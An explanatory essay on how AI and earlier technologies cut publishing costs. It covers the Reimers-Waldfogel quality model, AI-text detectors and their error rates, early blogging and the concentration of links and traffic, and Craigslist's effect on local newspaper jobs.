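# Cheaper publishing with AI and its effects on news, media and attention

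## What publishing costs, and what follows when the cost falls

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. The text comes from large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of writing how to continue a passage. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to get a news item, a travel guide or a chapter of a romance within a minute or so.

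Publishing was expensive for most of its history, and an industry of newspapers, magazines and book publishers grew up to pay for reporting, editing and presses. Their editors decided before publication what the public would get to read. Blogs and self-published e-books had weakened that arrangement well before any language model could write a readable page.

AI makes writing cheap, but its effects on publishing are still largely uncertain. It might bring in many new authors or only let existing ones work faster. The new works might find readers or go unread. If people do read them, they may read fewer older books and newspapers, and the people who paid for the old ways of publishing would then lose income. The outcome depends on which costs have fallen, how publishers earn their money, and how good the extra works are.

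### Which costs fall

Making the first copy of a work takes reporting, writing and editing. This first-copy cost is the same whether ten people read the work or ten million. Publishers then copy and distribute it, which once required paper, presses and trucks. Readers have to find the work, through a shop window, a search ranking or an advertisement. They also have to believe it, or at least expect it to be worth their time, and that usually takes a reputation built over years.

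The internet reduced the cost of copying and distribution, where newspapers spent most of their money. The Australian magazine Quadrant reported a breakdown of American newspapers' operating expenses by an analyst at the ratings agency Moody's, from when the business still depended mainly on print. Paper, printing, distribution and corporate functions took 70 cents of each dollar, advertising and marketing took 16, and editorial content took 14. Some of these costs have lasted. Canada's *Globe and Mail* told the trade site The Media Online that printing, newsprint and distribution still made up 38 percent of its costs, even after a determined effort to reduce them.

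A news outlet with no presses can spend most of its budget on editorial staff. CT Mirror, a foundation-funded site covering politics and policy in Connecticut, started with a seven-person editorial staff, most of whom worked from home or on the road. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, 75 percent of its budget went to editorial salaries. In its first fifteen months it ran on $1.1 million and produced about 2,400 stories, or roughly $460 a story.

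Language models reduce that remainder, though unevenly. Drafting, copy-editing, translation, illustration and audio narration have all become much cheaper. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which a GPT-based writing assistant cut the time people spent on writing tasks by roughly 40 percent and helped weaker writers most. They also describe a commercial service that promises "a fully formatted, human-level book in under 30 minutes".

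AI does less to reduce the cost of reporting. A model can go through published documents faster than any journalist, but somebody still has to attend the planning meeting, persuade a source to talk or obtain records that aren't online. Checking may take up a larger share of the work than before, because fluent drafts can contain errors that are hard to spot. Reimers and Waldfogel point to studies in which checking a model's output can take as much time as the model saves, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. The same tools also let a rival site rewrite someone else's story in seconds. The outlet that did the reporting then pays the whole first-copy cost but shares the visits with its rival.

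AI does not make a reputation easier to build either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, points out that buyers can hardly judge a book before they pay for it. Undisclosed machine text makes this harder. An author or newspaper that readers already trust may therefore benefit when many unknown names start publishing, even while losing some sales to them.

### Who pays, and with what

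Suppose a publisher earns $10 in advertising for every thousand visits. A story that costs $460 then needs 46,000 visits to pay for itself, while a page that costs ten cents to generate needs ten. Content farms, which publish large volumes of cheap pages to earn advertising money, exploit that difference. When a page needs only ten visits to break even, almost any subject can be profitable, and quality hardly matters as long as search engines and social networks keep sending people.

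Publishers that rely on subscriptions have a weaker incentive to put out large numbers of cheap articles. Readers pay in advance for a whole newspaper or magazine, largely because of what it has published before, so an additional cheap article adds little revenue and a run of bad ones may reduce it.

Other works earn a share of a pooled fund, as in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library for e-books. In a simple version, a service sets aside $1 million a month and its subscribers read 100 million pages, so each page earns its author one cent. If new works take 20 million of those pages and subscribers read no more than before, the authors already in the pool lose $200,000 between them, although the rate per page stays the same. A larger fund, or new subscribers drawn by the wider choice, would soften the loss. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu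 and colleagues, 2026) uses the word dilution for the general pattern, in which works multiply faster than the sales and top chart positions available to them, and the average work gets less.

Readers have limited time for all of this. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the point in a 1971 essay, excerpted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015). Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

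Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and he suggested that friends include the hours they spent reading the *New York Times* when working out what it cost them. A free article still takes time to read, and making it cheaper to write does not shorten that time. Simon concluded that a new information system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A language model that drafts articles adds to what there is to read, while one that ranks or summarises them may save readers time, possibly at the expense of publishers whose pages they no longer open.

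When reading is cheap and plentiful, people may spend more time on it and less on television or sleep. But they would have to add a great many hours to keep up with a supply of works that doubles or triples.

### More entry as more draws

Whether readers gain from the extra works depends on how good they are, which nobody, including publishers, knows before release. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore model each new work as a random draw, where most draws disappoint and a few turn out very well. When lower costs bring more entry, they also bring more chances of a success that a gatekeeper would have turned away. Aguiar and Waldfogel had earlier applied the idea to recorded music, where digital distribution allowed the release of many products of unpredictable quality, some of them good.

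Language models change how people write as well as how many people publish, so Reimers and Waldfogel set out three cases.

- More works arrive and their quality is spread exactly as before. The average stays put, and so does the quality at any given percentile. If entry doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the old 100th-best work is as good as the new 200th-best, and the new 100th-best is better than the old one. Readers gain.
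- The number of works stays the same but their average quality drops. Every percentile and every rank gets worse, and readers lose.
- Entry rises while average quality drops. Now the average and every percentile fall, but the 100th-best or 5,000th-best work may be better or worse than before, depending on how the extra volume compares with the fall in quality.

The paper illustrates more works with lower average quality using an example of 200,000 works before language models and 1,000,000 after. Quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods, and its mean falls from 0 to −0.5.

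On a bell curve, the 5,000th-best of 200,000 works is at the edge of the top 2.5 percent, 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so its quality is 1.96. The 5,000th-best of 1,000,000 works is at the edge of the top 0.5 percent, 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. Since the mean has dropped to −0.5, its quality is 2.08. The same calculation for other ranks gives the following.

| | 200,000 works, mean 0 | 1,000,000 works, mean −0.5 |
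|---|---|---|
| Average work | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20,000th-best | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| 5,000th-best | 1.96 | 2.08 |
| 735th-best | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 200th-best | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 100th-best | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Works above 2 | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| Works above 3 | 270 | 233 |

Readers get much better middle-ranked works and slightly worse top ones, with the dividing line at about the 735th place. With the paper's stated numbers, the 200th-best work falls from 3.09 to 3.04, although the caption to the illustration says it improves. Having five times as many works raises quality by 0.62 of a standard deviation at the 5,000th place but only 0.43 at the 100th, because a bell curve thins out faster further from its center. The mean falls by 0.5, which is less than the first gain and more than the second.

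The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the later distribution replaces the earlier one. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the works of the language-model era may instead be a mixture, with human writing much as it was and machine-aided writing added to it. Suppose the original 200,000 works stay and 800,000 that are weaker on average join them, with the overall mean still at −0.5. The 100th-best work then improves from 3.29 to about 3.37, because no rank can get worse when works are only added. The main question for the top of the market is therefore whether incumbents, the authors and publishers active before the cheaper tools arrived, keep producing what they produced before. That depends on whether they still get paid, which a model of quality draws does not cover.

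Reimers and Waldfogel use a standard formula from the study of consumer choice to calculate how much readers benefit from the distribution of quality. Consumer surplus (the value readers get beyond what they pay) is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the quality of a work and the sum runs over every available work. Extra works therefore add value, but at a sharply diminishing rate. In the example, the expected sum rises from about 330,000 to 1,000,000, and its logarithm from 12.7 to 13.8. With five times as many works, consumer surplus rises by roughly 9 percent, even though the top works are worse.

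In the formula, quality means whatever induces people to buy. In practice the economists infer it from usage, so a fine book that nobody comes across counts as a poor one. The latest revision of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, replaces "quality" with "usage" in its title. The formula also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through a longer list, which was Simon's concern. That omission is probably minor where filters such as reviews and rankings work well, but the gain could shrink or vanish where they work badly.

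### How anyone knows what a machine wrote

To apply any of this to real markets, researchers have to know which works a model wrote, and publishers seldom tell them. None of the 14,419 self-published e-books that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined included a statement on whether it contained AI text. Researchers therefore rely on AI detectors, software that estimates from a text's wording how much of it a language model wrote.

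GPTZero, one of the best-known commercial detectors, measures how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies through the text. Its rival Pangram trains a neural network on examples. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the developers have language models write a "mirror" of each human document, closely matched in content, so that the network has to learn differences in style rather than subject. They then run the network over a large pool of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags, and their mirrors, to the training set, and train again. The version that Pangram (2026) released in January splits a document into windows and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 and a label: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

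Anyone using such a score must choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of human texts flagged) and raises the false-negative rate (the share of machine texts missed). Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from four language models. Pangram flagged no human novels or résumés and at most 1 percent of short reviews, and it missed at most 2 percent of machine text in any genre. GPTZero and a third commercial product, Originality.ai, did somewhat worse, especially on short texts. An older open-source detector flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages depending on genre, so a detection result means very little without the name of the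 detector.

More recent tests also found few false alarms, but their results on missed machine-written text are less reassuring. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The detectors caught nearly everything a model wrote from a prompt of a few words, but they missed 10 to 18 percent when the model first saw five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, and about a quarter for scientific prose. In December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts in a set of 36,427 documents and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts whose human authorship they trusted.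 One of the co-authors works at Pangram. But Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, also caught 97 percent and raised one false alarm, so it is harder to attribute the result to a vendor's choice of test.

These errors mostly make estimates of how common AI text is too low. If a share p of texts is machine-written, a detector flags a share equal to p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate. If half the texts are machine-written and the detector misses a tenth of them, with no false positives, it flags 45 percent. False positives matter mainly where AI text is rare. If the true share is 2 percent and the detector still misses a tenth of AI texts, a false-positive rate of just 1 percent raises the estimate to 2.8 percent.

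The choice of detector matters too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI through GPTZero, which labelled 108 of them human. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero labelled only 10 as AI.

Authors who want to hide their use of AI can often do so. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to escape detection. A year later, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran machine-rewritten abstracts of academic papers through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4 percent of them.

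Even a detector that always identified AI wording correctly could not show how much a person had shaped the text. In August 2026 Pangram flagged an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the opinion pages defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *IdeaLens* and test whether detectors respond to a text's wording or its ideas. When they had models write documents from full outlines of human work, Pangram 4 flagged 92 percent of the results. They also asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from outlines of machine-generated ones, and Pangram flagged 8 percent. Their own detector, which is meant to judge a text's ideas from an outline alone, flagged 7 percent of the documents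 from human outlines and 68 percent of the human-written stories from machine outlines. It identifies the source of the ideas much better than Pangram, but it still misses about a third of the stories with machine-generated plots.

Lightly edited text is the most common case that is hard to classify. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts without seeing the papers. The research was still the authors' own, but Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. The error rate also depends on how researchers treat "mixed" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed and found very few false alarms, but the rate rose for both when "mixed" verdicts counted as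 AI.

The two large studies of e-books treat partly AI-written text differently. Reimers and Waldfogel run 1,000-word samples through Pangram and count as AI any sample that is not fully human. Only about 5 percent of their samples come out as part human and part machine, so the rule changes how few books are classified. Chakrabarty and colleagues run whole books and count every window that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written. A novelist who wrote every chapter and then had a model smooth the prose could be put in the same category as someone who generated the whole book from a one-line premise.

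## Blogging, 1999 to 2010

Publishing had already become almost free once, around 2000, with the spread of blogs, which are web pages of dated entries with the newest at the top. Bloggers wrote these entries themselves, so researchers can study them without having to detect AI-written text. In the mid-1990s, keeping such a page required learning some HTML (the code that tells a browser how to display text), renting server space and uploading files after every change. Blogger, launched in August 1999 by a small San Francisco company called Pyra Labs, let people publish by typing in a box and pressing a button. LiveJournal, another free service launched that year, worked in much the same way. Google bought Blogger in 2003, the year the free program WordPress came out, and by 2005 WordPress also had a hosted version.

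A blogger needed no press, server or editor. But an essay took as long to write as before, so the first-copy cost hardly changed. Blogging was therefore a narrower change than language models have been.

### Who took it up

*Bloggers* (Lenhart and Fox, 2006) drew on two sets of telephone interviews for the Pew Internet & American Life Project. A general survey of 7,012 American adults found that 8 percent of internet users, or about 12 million people, kept a blog, and other Pew polling found that about 57 million adults read blogs. Interviewers also called back people who had earlier said they blogged, and 233 of them answered detailed questions.

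Of those 233, 54 percent had never published their writing or other creations anywhere else. The margin of error was 7 points, so first-time authors made up between 47 and 61 percent of all bloggers. Applied to the national figure, 54 percent is about 6.5 million new authors. More than half of bloggers were under 30, compared with a quarter of internet users, and 60 percent were white, compared with 74 percent of internet users.

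Few bloggers set out to compete with newspapers. When asked for their main subject, 37 percent said their own life and experiences, and 11 percent said politics. About half wrote mostly for themselves, a third thought of their blog as a form of journalism, and 7 percent said making money was a major reason they blogged. The median blogger spent two hours a week on blogging. Still, 11 percent of 12 million bloggers is about 1.3 million people writing mainly about politics, far more than the number of political writers newspapers had ever published.

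The number of blogs grew even faster than the number of bloggers. Technorati, a search engine for blogs, found the total doubling every five to six months, and in March 2006 Newswatch's *Chinese bloggers grapple with the profit motive* (2006) gave an estimate of 30 million worldwide. Such totals overstate how many people were writing, because a quarter of Pew's bloggers had three or more blogs and many blogs were inactive. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that only 7.4 million of the 133 million blogs Technorati tracked, about 6 percent, had a new entry in the previous 120 days. Pew's own sample leans towards people who kept blogging, because Lenhart and Fox left out the 29 percent of people called back who had either given up blogging or declined a second interview.

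### Why readers gathered on a few blogs

In early 2003, when blogging was still small, many bloggers complained that an "A-list" was taking most of the traffic. Clay Shirky, a writer on internet culture, thought no one was to blame. In *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* (2003), he ranked 433 blogs by the number of links pointing to them. The top two, Glenn Reynolds's InstaPundit and Andrew Sullivan's blog, together had 5 percent of the links. The top dozen had 20 percent and the top 50 had half. The average blog had 31 links but the median had 15, and two-thirds of the blogs were below average.

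"Diversity plus freedom of choice creates inequality", Shirky argued, even if nobody intends it. In his example, a thousand people each pick ten favourite blogs. If they choose independently and have no tastes in common, every blog ends up with roughly the same number of fans. The result becomes unequal if each choice slightly raises the chance that the next person makes the same one. Alice chooses freely, Bob is a little likelier to like what Alice liked, and Carmen is likelier still to pick anything that both of them chose. Good writing, a friend's recommendation or the pleasure of reading what others read could each be enough to cause this.

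A few early links can give a blog a large advantage. Suppose ten equally good blogs have one link each, and every newcomer links to one of them, with a probability proportional to the links that blog already has. Each blog has a 10 percent chance of getting the first newcomer's link. If blog A gets it, A has 2 of the 11 links, and its chance of getting the next one is 18 percent, against 9 percent for each other blog. If A gets that one too, it has 3 of the 12 links, and its chance rises to 25 percent, against 8 percent for each other blog.

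After thousands of newcomers have joined, the leading blog has on average 29 percent of all links, the runner-up 19 percent, and the bottom five 18 percent between them. If newcomers had chosen independently, each blog would have about 10 percent. Because the blogs are identical, only early luck separates them, and a second run would probably produce a different leader. In the real blogosphere, new blogs also kept arriving with no links, which gave older ones a head start. The physicist Albert-László Barabási, whose work Shirky cites, had shown that steady growth combined with this kind of linking produces a power law, in which the number of links falls as a fixed power of a blog's rank.

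In the simplest power law, which Shirky offered as the basic shape, the blog in Nth place gets 1/N of what the leader gets. He noted that other formulas make the slope steeper or gentler, and the slope in his own figures is much gentler.

| Blogs, out of 433 | Actual share of links | Share if the Nth blog got 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 5% | 23% |
| Top 12 | 20% | 47% |
| Top 50 | 50% | 68% |

Later counts were also flatter than 1/N. The blog post *Celebrity in social networks* cites Technorati's top 100 list, where the first blog had about 80,900 links and the last had 4,900. Under 1/N, the last would have had about 809. In *Power Laws, Blogs, Newspapers and Movies*, Marks complained that Shirky had focused too much on the top few blogs and had drawn his charts on ordinary axes, which make it hard to tell whether a curve is a power law. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line.

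Shirky also predicted that inequality would grow as blogs multiplied. Under the 1/N rule, that depends on how inequality is measured. The median blog falls further behind the leader, getting 1/217 of the leader's links when there are 433 blogs and less than 1/2,000 when there are 4,330. But the top dozen's combined share of all links falls from 47 to 35 percent, because thousands of newcomers each take a little.

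Shirky considered the inequality mostly fair because starting a blog was free, popular bloggers lost their readers if they stopped writing, and no sharp line divided the A-list from the blogs just below it. He also thought that approval from hundreds of separate people would be hard to fake. But in his own model, people link to a blog partly because others have, so a hundred links may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. Shirky did expect good new blogs to have more trouble finding readers each year.

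### Hindman, Benkler and who got heard

Links measure readership only indirectly, so the political scientist Matthew Hindman also used traffic data in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009). According to Slee's review, *The Myth of Digital Democracy, by Matthew Hindman* (2010), he combined a map of the links among three million American political pages with records from Hitwise, a company that tracked what internet providers' customers visited. Hindman's chapter in *The Hyperlinked Society* (2008) reports that Hitwise's sample covered ten million American households and more than 800,000 sites, and that news and media sites drew 3 percent of all visits. The ten most popular news and media sites received 29 percent of the visits to such sites, compared with 19 percent of newspaper circulation for the ten largest newspapers and 27 percent of magazine circulation for the ten largest magazines.

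Audiences were more concentrated in a medium that anyone could enter than in print. Hindman found that the largest and smallest outlets had gained readers while mid-sized ones had lost them, above all local news organisations whose readers had moved to national ones. Slee quotes Hindman's term for this, "the missing middle".

Hindman told WNYC Studios that 75 percent of the thirty most-read bloggers had an advanced degree, compared with about a third of newspapers' opinion columnists. Waisman (2009), reviewing the book for *The New Atlantis*, described the top bloggers as professors, lawyers and working journalists. Hindman also told WNYC that union activists and religious conservatives were heard less online than elsewhere in public life.

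Apt. 11D's *The Evolution of the Political Blogosphere* (2010), by a blogger who had surveyed others in 2005, accepts most of this but not all. In that survey, 39 percent of bloggers had a bachelor's degree, 33 percent a master's, and 11 percent a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. But the piece describes the early independent bloggers as "a lower echelon of elites", junior academics and recent graduates who had no column and little prospect of one, and whose blogs won attention for their ideas. An untenured lecturer who gained a national audience this way was a real newcomer to the media, but was very different from Pew's typical blogger, who was under 30 and wrote about everyday life.

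Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, had given a more hopeful account in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Benkler accepted that a few sites attract most of the links, but he thought the web still compared well with commercial mass media, where a handful of owners and editors chose what the public saw. He described blogs on a subject as forming a cluster small enough for its members to notice one another. When an obscure member posts something good, others in the cluster link to it, a larger blog picks it up from them, and an A-list blog then brings it to a wide audience. Readers thus filter posts after publication, and the most popular blogs help spread the best ones.

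Hindman calls this the "trickle-up theory" and argues that it rests on a misreading. Benkler's main evidence was a study by David Pennock and colleagues, which found that links were spread fairly evenly within some kinds of site, but these were special cases. Wedding photographers in Maine do not compete with those in Florida, and universities link to one another because their professors already know each other. In most of the categories the study examined, more than 90 percent of links followed a winner-takes-all pattern. Hindman himself found hundreds of sites each on abortion, gun control and Congress, but fewer than a dozen on each subject received most of the links.

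Other critics thought that Hindman was measuring the wrong thing. The law blog Balkinization (2009) argued that, regardless of the traffic figures, political bloggers face constant correction from readers who comment, rate and share, and compete with others who answer their readers. The same writer still saw a fair amount of turnover at the top. Slee was impatient with this kind of defence and replied to several reviewers that Hindman had at least counted what people read instead of how much they wrote.

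Hindman has much better evidence about who got read, and nobody in the dispute produced rival numbers. But an audience count on an ordinary day cannot show whether Benkler's relay works on the rare day when an obscure blogger finds something important. Hindman concedes that it sometimes does. In 2006 a little-known blog posted over-friendly e-mails that Mark Foley, a Republican congressman, had sent to a former congressional page. ABC News then published far worse messages, and Foley resigned. In 2004 bloggers questioned the typography of documents about President George W. Bush's military service that CBS News had broadcast, and CBS eventually admitted that it could not authenticate them. In both cases established newsrooms did much of the reporting that followed.

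### Where the news came from

Such episodes were famous because they were unusual, and two research teams tried to measure how unusual. Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg followed quotations, because people repeat a politician's phrase more or less word for word and software can trace it from site to site. *Meme-tracking and the dynamics of the news cycle* (Leskovec 2010) describes how the team collected about a million articles a day from 1.6 million sites for three months at the end of the 2008 presidential campaign. The program grouped variants of each phrase, such as shortened or slightly garbled versions, and counted mentions over time.

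Attention to a phrase peaked on blogs about 2.5 hours after it peaked in the news media. The study counted the roughly 20,000 sites that Google News indexed as news media, and all other sites as blogs. The news sites were little more than 1 percent of the total but produced 44 percent of the mentions. Only 3.5 percent of phrases built up on blogs well before the overall peak and then moved into the news.

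Newspapers reported this as proof that blogs follow journalists. Nieman Lab's *In the news cycle, memes spread more like a heartbeat* (2009) pointed out that Google News also indexed Nieman Lab itself and large political blogs such as Daily Kos, Hot Air and Talking Points Memo, so the team had compared prominent sites with obscure ones. Kleinberg agreed that the dividing line was imprecise but said they had to draw one somewhere. The error matters most for the 3.5 percent figure, which is probably too low because a phrase that began on Daily Kos counted as starting in the news media.

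The order of the peaks also doesn't reliably show who was first. Mentions on the obscure sites typically rose a little before the peak in the news media and again after it, which is the "heartbeat" in Nieman Lab's title. And quotations favour professionals, because most of a campaign's memorable lines come from speeches and debates that reporters are paid to attend.

For Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010), researchers listed every outlet that regularly produced local news in Baltimore and found 53, from television stations to one-person blogs. Over three days in the week of July 19, 2009, 41 of them published a total of 715 local stories and the other 12 published none. The researchers then tracked the coverage of six of the week's biggest stories, including state budget cuts, a police shooting and the auction of an old cinema, noting which accounts added information.

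Eighty-three percent of the accounts contained nothing new. Of the other 17 percent, general newspapers such as the *Baltimore Sun* produced 48 percent, local television 28 percent, specialist business and legal papers 13 percent and radio 7 percent. The remaining 4 percent came from nine new outlets, which included blogs and local websites. At least five Baltimore blogs covered crime, but only two mentioned the police shooting, and only briefly.

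A local website did break one of the six stories, reporting that the state transit agency planned to put listening devices on buses. Nobody noticed for days, until a *Sun* reporter saw the item and wrote about it. The agency dropped the plan within hours. Most of the coverage came after that, yet ten of the fourteen local stories described the plan as still under consideration. Benkler's relay worked here, but it depended on a newspaper reporter with time to read blogs.

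iMediaEthics' *Study Finds Mainstream Media, Not New Media, Write Most New Stories* warned that the study covered one city for one week, and that some commentators wrongly applied it to the whole country. The choice of stories also skews the result. Government officials prompted 63 percent of the coverage, mostly through announcements and police statements, which outlets with staff at the statehouse and police headquarters are best placed to report. A blog about one neighbourhood's schools could have broken a story every day that week without being counted.

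Even so, the choice of stories alone cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 4 percent and 95 percent. More than four dozen outlets produced local news, but most of what they published repeated the work of a few shrinking newsrooms. The *Sun* had run 49 stories on a comparable week of budget cuts in 1991. In 2009 it ran six in print and six more online, as papers across the country cut staff for lack of advertising.

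### What bloggers wrote for money

Most bloggers earned nothing. Newswatch reported in 2006 that almost no blog had significant advertising income. Its main example was the actress Xu Jinglei, China's most popular blogger. Her blog on the portal Sina had drawn more than 11 million visitors, but Sina said it had no plans to sell advertising on its celebrity blogs. Smaller blogs earned little even where advertising was available. At $10 per thousand visits, with half going to the host, a blog with 200 visits a day would earn its author $365 a year.

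In September 2007 a major Chinese portal began to offer its bloggers half of the advertising revenue from their blogs. Bloggers could choose whether to join, so researchers could compare those who did with those who did not, before and after the programme began. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, analysed 4.4 million posts from both groups, using bloggers' tags to judge how popular the subjects were. After the programme began, the share of posts on popular subjects rose by about 13 percentage points among those who joined, relative to those who did not. About half of the increase came from a shift towards the stock market, celebrities and sex.

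Sun and Zhu also measured the quality of posts, using the share of readers who bookmarked them and the number of characters, pictures and video clips they contained. Once bloggers were earning money, they chose more crowded subjects and put more effort into their posts, and quality rose. The effect was strongest for moderately popular blogs, which makes sense because a writer with a dozen readers has little to gain from changing subject.

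The obvious weakness is that bloggers chose to join, and those who did may already have been planning to seek a bigger audience. Sun and Zhu's result held up when they matched participants with similar non-participants and checked whether the two groups had been diverging before the programme began. The result also bears on Shirky's reasons for considering popularity fair. If bloggers choose subjects partly for their traffic, readers get more of what is already popular, and free publishing adds less variety than the number of blogs suggests.

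### From blogs to newsletters

Shirky predicted in 2003 that the word "blog" would stop meaning anything specific. The most popular bloggers would become part of the mainstream media, the least popular would go on writing for friends, and a middle group would keep small, loyal audiences. That is roughly what happened. Andrew Sullivan, one of the two leaders in Shirky's ranking, took his blog to *Time*, *The Atlantic* and *The Daily Beast*. People who had kept a blog for friends moved to Facebook and Twitter, where posting was even easier and their friends were already there. Blogging software remained in wide use after these people stopped blogging. The survey firm W3Techs found that WordPress ran about 43 percent of all websites in 2025, though many of those are shops and company pages.

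Some of the middle group have turned to paid newsletters. Substack, which opened in 2017, lets writers send posts by e-mail and charge for them, and keeps 10 percent of the price. Sullivan joined in 2020. The company announced in March 2025 that it had passed five million paid subscriptions. Writers have their readers' addresses, so their posts reach those readers without a search engine or a link from a bigger site. They also need far fewer readers. A thousand people paying $5 a month bring in $54,000 a year after Substack's cut, before card fees. A blog earning $10 per thousand visits would need 5.4 million visits a year to earn as much.

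Few newsletters have a thousand paying readers. If 50,000 writers shared the five million subscriptions equally, each would have 100, worth $5,400 a year at the same price. The actual split is bound to be much less equal, so most writers would earn less.

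## Craigslist and the local newspaper

Craigslist, a classified-ads website that carried no news, took a good deal of income from newspapers, whereas blogs competed with them for readers but took hardly any. Craig Newmark started it in San Francisco in 1995 as an e-mail list for friends and turned it into a website the following year. It opened in nine more American cities in 2000, and it covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. People could advertise a flat or a car in minutes, nearly always for free. Craigslist charged only brokers letting flats in New York and employers in some big cities.

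### How small ads paid for reporting

A classified ad was a few lines of text, printed in a separate section with hundreds of others. People paid for one because much of the town got the paper. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, put American newspapers' income in 2000 at $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers. Classifieds brought in 40 percent of the advertising money, or nearly $20 billion, which was about a third of the combined income from advertising and readers.

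The people who bought these ads had no reason to care what the paper reported as long as enough readers saw the ad. Many local papers had no rival in town and made large profits from advertising. They spent some of that money on reporting that journalists valued more than readers or advertisers did, such as local politics, which costs more to cover than sport.

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, modelled a newspaper that sells to readers, classified advertisers and display advertisers (the shops and firms that buy space beside the articles). Each extra reader makes the ads worth more, so the newspaper keeps its price low to gain readers. In the model, each reader brings in (m + n)/4 of advertising income, where m and n measure the demand for classified and display ads. The most profitable price is one half minus half of that income, on a scale where 1 is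 the most any reader would pay.

Suppose the most a resident would pay for a copy of the town's paper varies evenly from nothing to $1. With no advertising, the paper earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the town buys it. If each reader also brings in 60 cents of advertising, the best price is 20 cents, and 80 percent of the town buys the paper. A free website then takes away 20 cents of classified income per reader. The best price rises to 30 cents, 70 percent of the town buys the paper, and its income per resident drops from 64 cents to 49. If it had kept the price at 20 cents, it would have earned 48 cents, so raising the price recovers only 1 cent. Display advertisers also pay an eighth less per ad, because fewer people see it.

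Actual prices moved the same way. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014) compared papers that relied heavily on classifieds with the rest, before and after Craigslist reached them. At the heavily reliant papers, classified rates fell by 20.7 percent, circulation by 4.4 percent and display rates by 3.1 percent, while subscription prices rose by 3.3 percent, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*.

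Seamans and Zhu estimated that people who placed classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. The public's total gain may be larger, because by 2010 Craigslist was receiving more than 50 million new ads a month, many of them presumably for things nobody would have paid a newspaper to advertise. The saving was also a direct loss to newspapers. If papers had only made less profit, the money would have moved from their owners to people selling cars and sofas, but if they also reported less, their readers lost something too.

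### Craigslist arrives, city by city

Djourelova, Durante and Martin set out to measure that second loss by studying Craigslist. Its effect is easier to isolate because it opened in different places at different times and competed for only one kind of newspaper income. Comparing newspapers before and after the internet would not work, because search engines, broadband and online news arrived in the same years.

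The researchers digitised the yearbooks of the trade publisher Editor & Publisher for 1995 to 2010, which list the staff of more than 1,500 daily newspapers by name and job title. For each paper, they recorded when Craigslist opened a site for its home county and whether the paper had a classified ads manager in 2000, which they took as a sign that it depended on classifieds. In a subsample of 262 papers, those with such a manager gave about 35 percent more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one.

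The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. For a paper n in year t, a simplified version of the equation is:

jobs = β × (Craigslist has arrived) + γ × (Craigslist has arrived and the paper has a classifieds manager) + a constant for each paper + a constant for each year

The constant for each paper accounts for lasting differences between papers, such as those between a large city daily and a small-town paper. The constant for each year accounts for anything that affected all papers at once, such as a recession. The full equation also adjusts for population, the number of local internet providers and the make-up of the county. β measures the effect on papers without a classifieds manager, and γ measures the additional effect on papers with one. For jobs, β was +0.3, too small to distinguish from zero, and γ was −3.0. The average paper listed 21.4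 jobs, so the additional loss at papers that depended on classifieds was about 14 percent of the average paper's jobs. Averaged over all papers, the loss was about 6 percent.

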